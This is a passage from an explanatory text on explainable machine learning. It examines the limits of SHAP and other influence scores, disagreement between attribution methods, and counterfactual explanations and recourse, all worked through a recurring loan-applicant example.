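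Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that raising income raises the score, and the alternative is that it lowers the score. The user sees only the contributions and follows some rule for rejecting the null hypothesis, which may involve chance. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis among all models for which the alternative is true. The argument has four steps:

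1. For any behaviour near the case and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its contribution.
2. A model in which income raises the score and one in which it lowers the score can therefore have identical contributions.
3. The rule has the same information about both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, r.
4. Specificity is then at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r, so they add up to no more than 1.

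A coin toss has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, which also add up to 1. No rule for reading the contributions can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. The same argument applies to judging whether a model ignores a feature. Some conclusions from SHAP may still be right, but the scores alone cannot show which ones.

If Ana knows that the lender uses a weighted sum, she can divide her debt's contribution of −10 by the 10 thousand she owes above the average and find that each thousand lowers her score by one point. This doesn't work for her income, because she would have to divide 0 by 0. The slope gives the right answer for a small enough change in any model that has a slope at that point. For income, it is +1 in the lender's model and −1 in the model with a dip.

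### Are misleading scores rare in practice?

Misleading contributions can be common even in models that weren't designed to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues first checked this for a simple family of one-feature models, a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. Under the conditions they set, the contribution had the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets: five tables (wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For 20 test cases per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. They then checked whether they could use the influence scores to predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was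 unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME, plain slopes and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of a case, did much better on some of the data tables. No method did much better than guessing on images.

The poor result for direction is partly due to how the team read the scores. They treated a high contribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, as some published studies do. This rule fails even for the lender's formula, where P3's low debt contributed +5 to the score although more debt would lower it. In a weighted sum, the sign is reliable only if the feature's value is above its baseline value. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum instead of its average. The experiment is good evidence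 against a common way of using the scores, but weaker evidence that they contain no useful information.

A newer result describes which models make explanations informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with what a person already knows about the type of model. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for a random sample of other cases that was still possible when the person knew only the prediction. Their results for tabular data include:

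| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchors with a precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a fixed maximum depth |

Ana's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for applicants who share at least one feature value with her. A deep enough decision tree can use tiny branches to give a sample of other applicants any outputs without changing Ana's SHAP values. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this problem.

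This result concerns what a person can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely than others, so they have not shown that misleading scores are common. They also accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their results suggest that a lender who refuses Ana a loan should also tell her how simple the model is, because she cannot learn this from the scores.

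### A feature that decides the output but scores zero

Létoffé and colleagues give a counterexample with only two features, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consider the case where both are 1. The output is 1 because A is 1, and changing B would make no difference. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average outputs behind the SHAP scores are:

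| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 5/4 |
| A and B | 1 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives:

- A: (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/2 × −1/4) = 0
- B: (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 0) = 1/4

Adding A first raises the average by a quarter, while adding it second lowers the average by a quarter, so the two effects cancel out. B gets credit because it matters when A is 0, but A is not 0 in this case.

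*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows that B's score can be any size. If the outputs in the first two rows are 1 − 6c and 1 + 2c, A still scores 0 and B scores c. With c = 100, B would score 100, although changing B would still do nothing. Létoffé and colleagues also built models with continuous inputs and gradually changing outputs that have the same problem, so it is not limited to yes-or-no features.

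Defenders of SHAP can reply that the scores measure something else. B's score of 1/4 has a clear meaning, since learning that B is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4 for someone who doesn't yet know A. The score also doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because B's contribution to the empty set isn't zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this reply and rejects it, arguing that such scores would mislead the people who use them under any interpretation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that earlier researchers had described Shapley values as assigning zero to any feature with no influence on the prediction.

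The reply is mathematically correct, because Ana's income contributed nothing to the gap between her score and the average. But the same reasoning means that SHAP cannot support many of the conclusions people draw from it, including those in the cancer study. A lender could avoid some of the confusion by labelling the number "difference from the average applicant" instead of "importance".

### Logic-based explanations and corrected scores

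Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's rule but changing the quantity it divides among the features. Their method builds on abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, with no unnecessary features. It resembles an anchor that has to hold for every possible input. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the output if their values changed, again with no unnecessary features. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation.

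In the counterexample, A is the only abductive explanation and B is irrelevant. The corrected scores use this value for each set of features S:

v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the output, otherwise 0

A now scores 1 and B scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

Suppose that, in Ana's case, incomes can range from 30 to 50 and debts from 10 to 30. No two of her features guarantee a refusal, because an income of 50, a debt of 15 or two years in the job would each be enough for approval. Only all three together guarantee it, so each scores 1/3. If her income were 30, it would guarantee a refusal when combined with either her debt or her time in the job. Income would then score 2/3 and the other two features 1/6 each.

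These scores correctly show that Ana's income matters to the decision. But they are never negative, so they don't show whether a higher income would help or hurt. They also don't show how large a change she would need. For a numerical output, such as her score of 15, the analyst must also decide how much it can change and still count as the same output.

The calculation can be slow. Analysts usually sample random feature orders, as they do for other Shapley values, but they also have to check whether each set of features guarantees the output. For a single decision tree, *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that several related questions can be answered in polynomial time, whereas an earlier approach that first simplifies the tree's logical formula can take exponential time. For complex models, the check may be too slow.

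The software for corrected scores, nuSHAP, avoids this by checking only a sample of cases. The time for each check grows in proportion to the number of features times the number of cases. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then accurate for the sample but may not be accurate for the model. Ana's case shows how serious this can be if the sample contains only her and the four past applicants:

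| Scores for Ana's refusal | Income | Debt | Two years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Corrected, all possible applicants | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Corrected, five sampled applicants | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In one example, a woman is refused a loan, and no one else in the sample has her income or her debt, so either one appears to guarantee a refusal. Her time in the job gets an influence score of zero, although two years in the job would have got her the loan. A larger sample would help, as would treating similar incomes or debts as equal.

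Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. nuSHAP was faster for the digits, taking 49 seconds per case compared with 281, but slower for some of the tabular datasets. They also scored how well the two methods' rankings of the top five features matched, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average score was 0.84 for a small tabular dataset of iris flowers, but below 0.6 for most of the other tabular datasets and zero for the digits.

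They conclude that researchers should reassess important findings that depend on SHAP. This is reasonable where a finding treats a zero score as "no effect". The low overlap alone doesn't show that SHAP's rankings are wrong, since the two tools measure different things and nuSHAP's scores depend on the sample.

### When methods disagree about the same prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used influence scores at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were concerned when methods differed in their top features, the order of those features or the signs of their scores, but most did not expect the numbers to match. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy had a positive score in one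 explanation and a negative one in another.

The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on data about reoffending, credit, news stories and photographs. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Agreement varied widely in the other tests:

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
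|---|---|---|
| Photographs, scored by patch | LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |
| News stories | LIME and the other methods, on average | 0.27 |
| News stories | KernelSHAP and the other methods, on average | 0.11 |

Some of this disagreement is expected. On the reoffending data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed much less with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so they can give the same feature opposite signs and both be right, as with P3's debt.

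Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners had no consistent way to choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 people, about half of them from the earlier interviews, pairs of explanations that strongly disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Common reasons were a method's theory or how recent it was (33%), a match with the participant's intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no clear way to resolve them. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky for someone looking for faults, because a surprising score may be the first sign of a fault.

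Later researchers have tried to find the causes. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and handle interactions, then looks for groups of similar cases where the explanations agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can still have different explanations, depending on the type of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear, as income and debt are in the lender's records. For example, "half of income + 5" and "debt + 10" fit the same four records, but a faithful ranking has to change from one formula to the other.

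Another approach is to train the model so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods one of the training goals and lets developers control how much of it they get. This could make a model easier to work with, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Developers could also choose a method by testing how faithful its explanations are to the model, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that these tests disagree with one another too.

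*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each depends on different assumptions. It recommends that researchers report those assumptions, including the baseline and the treatment of missing features. Reporting them would explain many conflicts, but Ana would still need to know which assumptions fit her question. It also wouldn't justify differences caused by too few samples, which are calculation errors.

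### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs to find out. If Ana wants to know how an extra thousand of income would affect her score, the lender can change her income from 40 to 41 and see the score rise from 15 to 16. This takes one query and doesn't require a baseline.

More general questions take more queries. Suppose the lender wants to know whether any small change in a feature could noticeably move the output. It can try n random changes and look for a large enough effect. If the model is sensitive to the feature, the probability of detecting this is at least:

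1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the largest change to the feature, and L is the maximum rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five queries detect an effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The test never reports an effect for a feature that has none in that range. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect more than 90% of the time would take about 20,000 queries.

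Direct queries therefore work well for narrow questions, but the lender still needs to know something about the model. Unless it knows a limit on how fast the output can change, it could miss a sharp jump between two values it tried. Ana also can't run the queries herself unless the lender gives her access, and she may not know which ones to ask for, especially if she needs to change several features at once.

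## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

Ana may not know which changes to ask the lender about, but software can search for them by running the model on altered versions of her application until one is approved. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "If your income had been 50 instead of 40, you would have got the loan." Anyone with access to the model can check this statement with one query, which is not true of an influence score.

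In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave a certain score because some features had certain values, and that it would have given a different score if those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

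### Searching for the nearest change

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. The search for a counterfactual keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the changed input x′ that minimises:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the original and changed inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises changing the input. The software repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

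For Ana, y′ is 25. With λ at 0.01, the best answer raises her income by 5 and gives a score of only 20. With λ at 0.1 the rise is 9.5, and with λ at 1 it is 9.95. The score approaches 25 without reaching it, so the lender would need to set y′ slightly above 25. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid this problem with a penalty that falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold.

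Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over features k, of |x′ₖ − xₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a feature's values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper if the feature varies a lot among past cases. Three single changes would each raise Ana's score to 25:

| Change | Size of change | MAD among past applicants | Distance |
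|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Debt from 25 to 15 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Two years in job | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The smallest change that would give her the missing 10 points is a higher income. Yet income has a Shapley value of zero for her score, because she earns the average.

The choice of distance can change which counterfactual is nearest. Without the division by MAD, two years in the job would be nearest, at a distance of 1 compared with 10 for the other two. Squaring each scaled change would favour a mixture, because raising income by 8 and cutting debt by 2 would give a distance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. With absolute differences, the same mixture has a distance of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so changing income alone is better. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute differences because these tend to leave most features unchanged.

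The researchers tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but a plain squared distance produced counterfactuals with race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had an impossible grade average of −1.6. Absolute differences divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD) gave more sensible results. For one student, the network would have predicted an average grade if the exam score had been 34 instead of 39 and the earlier grades had stayed the same.

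### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The same search can produce adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues call one type of adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

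*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) treats counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, and argues that they differ in what their features mean to people. Ana can understand "ten thousand more income", but not a list of tiny changes to thousands of pixels. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the definitions also differ, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks a lot like a particular 3.

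Freiesleben's distinction between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is clear, but the search cannot apply it because its formula does not include the correct answer. An input can also be both. If replacing the snow in a photograph of a wolf changes a classifier's output to "husky", the new output is wrong, but the change is still a good explanation of what the classifier relies on.

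### Changes to the input and changes in the world

The idea of a nearest change comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible world closest to ours where A happens. Lewis used this to analyse causes. Counterfactual explanations are narrower, because they describe only what the model would do with a different input.

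For example, Ana would have got the loan with an income of 50 if her debt had stayed at 25, because the lender's formula gives 50 − 25 = 25. But with a better-paid job, she might also have borrowed more. If her debt rose by half of any increase in income, as it does across the past applicants, an extra 10 of income would bring her score only to 20, and she would need an extra 20 to reach 25.

Answering the causal question requires a model of how income affects debt. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) compares counterfactual explanations with the results of one causal method and stresses that the usual software relies only on the trained model. Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that changing features independently is reasonable when looking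 for mistakes in a record. For example, if a clerk mistyped Ana's debt, correcting it would not affect her income.

### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual describes a change that would not have altered the outcome, such as "Even if your income had been 49, the lender would have refused you." It answers the "how to still be this" question. According to *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), a good counterfactual usually makes the smallest change that alters the outcome, while a good semifactual often makes the largest possible change to one feature without altering it.

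Semifactuals can be useful after a good result. In Aryal and Keane's example, Mark has borrowed $20,000 and learns that the bank would also have lent him $65,000. Their method adds a reason, here his credit score. It increases the loan in steps and tracks how much each feature contributes to the approval. It then looks for a semifactual where the loan amount's contribution falls, and gives the feature whose contribution rises most as the reason. They found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight existing methods, none of which searches for it.

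Semifactuals can also mislead. Ana could easily conclude from the one about an income of 49 that her income hardly matters, although an income of 50 would get her the loan.

### Requirements that conflict

A counterfactual first has to be valid, meaning that it produces the desired output. Researchers usually add several other requirements:

- closeness: the total change is small
- sparsity: few features change
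- plausibility: the changed case resembles real ones
- diversity: if there are several counterfactuals, they differ from each other
- stability: the counterfactual still works after the lender retrains its model.

To see how they conflict, suppose the lender retrains its model and gets another formula that fits the four past applicants: 1.5 × income − 2 × debt − 5, plus 10 for two years in the job. The table compares four counterfactuals for Ana. The fourth column shows how far her debt would be from the pattern in the records, where debt equals half of income minus 5.

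| Change | Distance | Features changed | Gap from the pattern | Score now | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Debt 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Two years in job | 2 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Income 50 and debt 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The nearest change is not the most plausible, because none of the past applicants with an income of 50 owed as much as 25. It also stops working after retraining. A debt of 15 fits the pattern and still works after retraining, since every formula in this family gives the same scores to applicants who fit it. But it is twice as far from Ana's application, and it would fail if the lender raised its threshold by one point. The last change, which would make Ana's record identical to P4's, clears the threshold by five points but changes two features.

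*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) calls the trade-off between closeness and plausibility the least resolved part of this research. Researchers measure plausibility in several ways. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the data and calculates how likely the changed case would be. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around the changed case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Another measure, which *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) calls the oracle score, checks whether two independently trained classifiers both give the desired result. With the two formulas above, Ana's income of 50 would fail this check, while a debt of 15 would pass.

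The obvious measure of sparsity is the number of features changed. This count is hard to include in a search that moves in small steps because it changes only in whole numbers, so Mothilal and colleagues adjust the counterfactuals after the search. A lender could do something similar by resetting one changed feature at a time to its original value and keeping each reset if the applicant would still get the loan.

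Mothilal and colleagues also developed DiCE, a widely used method for finding several different counterfactuals together. It minimises:

average miss from the desired output + λ₁ × average distance from the case − λ₂ × diversity

DiCE measures diversity with the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at a distance D from each other, the determinant is 1 − [1 ÷ (1 + D)]². With the distance used above, counterfactuals with incomes of 50 and 51 are 0.1 apart and have a diversity of 0.17. A counterfactual with an income of 50 and another with a debt of 15 are 3 apart and have a diversity of 0.94, but this pair is further from Ana on average, at 1.5 compared with 1.05.

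To make counterfactuals stable, the search can require the desired output from a set of models that retraining might produce. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) varied how much stability the search requires. On both datasets in that test, stricter settings steadily increased stability but also moved the counterfactuals further from the original input. Moderate settings achieved most of the improvement in stability with a small increase in distance, so a lender may be able to provide a longer-lasting counterfactual that is still close to the applicant's original data.

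Most methods combine the requirements in a weighted sum, so the result depends on the weights, and good scores can make up for a bad one. *CounterFlowNet* multiplies the scores instead. A counterfactual that scores 1 for validity, 0.9 for closeness, 1 for sparsity and 0 for plausibility would have an average of 0.73 but a product of 0.

Methods are difficult to compare because studies have used different data, models and definitions, so Furman and colleagues built a common benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets. Most of the methods for single cases achieved perfect validity, so they differ mainly in how well they meet the other requirements.

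### How hard it is to find the best counterfactual

Finding Ana's nearest change is easy because the lender uses a weighted sum. For other models, a search guaranteed to find the nearest change may take far too long, because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible inputs.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on this problem. Most concern the question "Is there a valid counterfactual that requires no more than a given amount of change?" for models with yes-or-no features. In the table below, "polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers can be verified in polynomial time, and NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. Most computer scientists believe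 that no polynomial-time method exists for either, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

| Model | Closeness only | Closeness and plausibility | Closeness and stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold | Polynomial | NP-complete | Open |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Open | Open |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours | NP-complete | Open | Open |
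| Sum or average of many trees | NP-hard | Open | Open |

ReLU units, a common building block of neural networks, replace negative values with zero. The plausibility results assume that another neural network classifies cases as plausible or implausible. Under this assumption, finding a counterfactual becomes hard even for a weighted sum, for which it is otherwise easy.

Artelt and colleagues also proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. The factor applies to the whole quantity that the search minimises, which is the miss from the desired output plus the weighted distance from the original input. The proofs construct models for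 which finding a good counterfactual would solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle.

Semifactuals are no easier to compute than counterfactuals. For a ReLU network, finding the largest change that does not alter the result is NP-complete. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the result belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the model is a weighted sum of its inputs.

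These are worst-case results, and ordinary models may be much easier to search than the ones in the proofs. The new theorems also cover only yes-or-no inputs, not continuous features such as income and debt. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. This seems sensible for most purposes. However, a lender that uses a neural network and an ordinary search can then truthfully tell Ana that a change would have worked, but usually not that no smaller change would have.

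### Properties that no method can combine

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, approached the subject by listing nine properties, or axioms, that a method might have:

- success: every case gets at least one explanation
- non-triviality: no explanation is empty
- equivalence: cases with the same decision get the same explanations
- feasibility: explanations contain only values that the case has
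- coreness: explanations contain only values shared by every case with that decision
- sceptical validity: replacing all the values in the explanation changes the decision, whatever the new values are
- novelty: explanations contain only values that the case lacks
- strong validity: every case with the values in the explanation gets a different decision
- weak validity: putting the values in the explanation into this case changes its decision.

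They proved that no method can have success together with any of these combinations:

1. non-triviality and coreness
2. feasibility and sceptical validity
3. novelty and strong validity
4. feasibility and weak validity
5. non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
6. non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
7. non-triviality, equivalence and novelty.

Every conflict involves success, so a method can avoid them all if it sometimes gives no explanation. The third conflict matters most for Ana because it means a lender cannot promise every applicant a list of new values that would lead to a different decision for anyone who had them.

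Amgoud and Cooper also showed that particular sets of axioms produce five types of counterfactual. "Necessary" reasons are values whose absence would change the decision, and "sufficient" reasons are values whose presence would change it. To illustrate them, suppose the lender's applicants can have an income of 30, 40 or 50, a debt of 15 or 25, and either answer about time in the job:

| Type | Meaning for Ana's refusal | Example |
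|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every refused applicant has | None |
| Local necessary reason | Values of Ana's whose replacement always leads to approval | Debt of 25 |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that always lead to approval, including any Ana already has | Income of 40 and debt of 15 |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Values Ana lacks that always lead to approval | Income of 50 |
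| Credulous sufficient reason | Values Ana lacks that lead to approval if the rest of her application stays the same | Debt of 15 |

Ana's income of 40 is not a necessary reason, because changing it to 30 would not help her. A debt of 15 is only a credulous reason, because the lender would still refuse someone with that debt, an income of 30 and less than two years in the job.

Nearly all existing methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These explanations are reliable for the person who receives them, but a friend of Ana's who also wants a loan shouldn't treat hers as a general rule. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter, although they do not always exist.

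They also examined how hard each type of explanation is to compute for a model written as a logical formula with yes-or-no features. Checking that a proposed change works is quick, but checking that no closer change exists is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method. Finding an explanation is NP-hard for every type except sceptical sufficient reasons. If any sceptical sufficient reason exists, reversing every answer on the form is also one, so the software needs to check only that case. The resulting explanation is correct, but few applicants would find it helpful to be told to change every answer.

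### Images and text

For photographs and scanned documents, an ordinary search for counterfactuals tends to find adversarial examples. Freiesleben attributes this to the very large number of possible images, most of which are unlike anything in the training data. An input that is close to the original but that the model assigns to another class is therefore likely to be one it handles badly.

Developers use generative models to keep the changes realistic. *DocVCE*, a method by Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), explains how a classifier sorts scanned documents into types. It uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise:

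1. The software compresses the original image and adds noise to it.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the desired class, while a penalty on distance keeps it close to the original.
3. A filter compares the classifier's gradient with one from the diffusion model itself, patch by patch, and discards the parts that point in very different directions. This is meant to prevent adversarial changes.
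4. The software restores patches of the original image that make little difference to the result, then produces a map of the remaining changes.

The last step is particularly useful for documents. Classifiers often respond to layout and fonts, so the first three steps may alter the whole page.

Researchers check counterfactual images for validity, closeness and realism. Realism is the hardest to judge, since an image can look convincing and still contain changes that come from the generative model's learned patterns instead of the classifier's. The map of changes helps people spot these changes.

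For text, the simplest approach is to delete words. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method by Martens and Provost that looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as "adult". Because the method could not add or replace words, it missed explanations that depended on something absent from the page.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

Ana has infinitely many valid counterfactuals, because any rise in income and cut in debt that add up to 10 would get her the loan. Even the nearest one may not be unique. If the MAD for debt were 10 instead of 5, changing her income and changing her debt would be equally close.

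In practice the lender or its software supplier chooses which counterfactuals to show, often without intending to, by setting the distance measure, the features that can change and the number of results. Some of these choices are hard to notice, such as the measure in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), which is the angle between two lists of scaled feature values. By that measure alone, doubling every scaled value would count as no change. The starting point of the search can also affect the result, and Wachter and colleagues suggest using the different results from random starting points as a set of alternatives.

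A single counterfactual can be true and still leave out what Ana most needs to know. If the lender tells her only that an income of 50 would have changed the outcome, she won't learn that the lender also considers time in the job. If a clerk entered her debt as 25 instead of 15, she will have no particular reason to check it.

A counterfactual explanation can also hide discrimination. Of the five law students whose counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues published, the two black students would have needed to be white and have a higher exam score to get an average predicted grade. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, so someone who saw only those might wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. A counterfactual shows that the decision depended on the features it changes, but not that the other features were irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues consider large-scale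 statistical analysis a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

Showing several different counterfactuals reduces these problems. Mothilal and colleagues tested how much a set of them reveals about a model's behaviour near one case, using data on bail, income and two kinds of credit decision. They predicted the model's decision for other nearby cases by copying the result of the most similar example in the set. These predictions were about as accurate as LIME's, which come from a model fitted for that purpose.

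A longer list takes more effort to read and may include changes that Ana cannot make. Three statements would cover every feature for her refusal: an income of 50, a debt of 15, or two years in the job. With dozens of features, the lender would have to leave some out, and should then tell applicants how it chose the changes it shows and which features it kept fixed.

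## Recourse, contestability and the legal right to an explanation

Ana can respond to the lender's refusal in two ways. She can find out what the lender requires, change her circumstances and apply again, which researchers call recourse. Or she can argue that the refusal was wrong and ask the lender to overturn it. Contestability means that she can do this successfully.

Recourse and contestation require different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and expects the lender's help, while someone contesting it suspects an error that the lender may have reasons to hide. The relevant features often differ as well. Ana cannot make herself younger, so a counterfactual about her age would be useless for recourse, but if the model used age, it could be her best argument that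 the refusal was unfair.

### Changes that Ana can make

Recourse has to be actionable, meaning that the person can carry it out. Software can keep features such as age fixed when searching for counterfactuals, but it also needs information about how hard the other changes are, which varies between people. Staying in a job for two years may be easy for Ana but impossible for someone on a one-year contract. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, cited by Huang and Grote, argue that recommendations must be both actionable and sufficiently varied to give people real options.

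A list of changed features can still be poor advice. Huang and Grote summarise an objection by Karimi and colleagues that a counterfactual describes a different record without explaining how to reach it, and usually treats the features as independent. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action instead of the nearest record, using a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature responds to the others.

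Suppose again that Ana's debt rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of income:

debt = 0.5 × income + u

Here u covers everything else that affects her debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use Ana's record to find u, which is 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5.
2. Raise her income by a. Her debt becomes 0.5 × (40 + a) + 5 = 25 + 0.5a.
3. Calculate the new score, which is (40 + a) − (25 + 0.5a) = 15 + 0.5a.

This is why she needs an extra 20 of income and not 10. The table compares this with her other options.

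| Action | Income | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 10 more, borrow as usual | 50 | 30 | 20 | refusal |
| Earn 20 more, borrow as usual | 60 | 35 | 25 | approval |
| Earn 10 more, take on no new debt | 50 | 25 | 25 | approval |
| Pay off 10 of debt | 40 | 15 | 25 | approval |
| Stay until she has two years in the job | 40 | 25 | 25 | approval |

The ordinary counterfactual "if your income had been 50" tacitly assumes the third row. A lender that gives this advice should add that Ana must not borrow more in the meantime. The causal equation also means that earning more is no longer nearer than paying off debt. When each change is divided by the feature's typical variation, earning 10 more has a distance of 1 and paying off 10 of debt has a distance of 2. But Ana now needs to earn 20 more, which also has a distance of 2.

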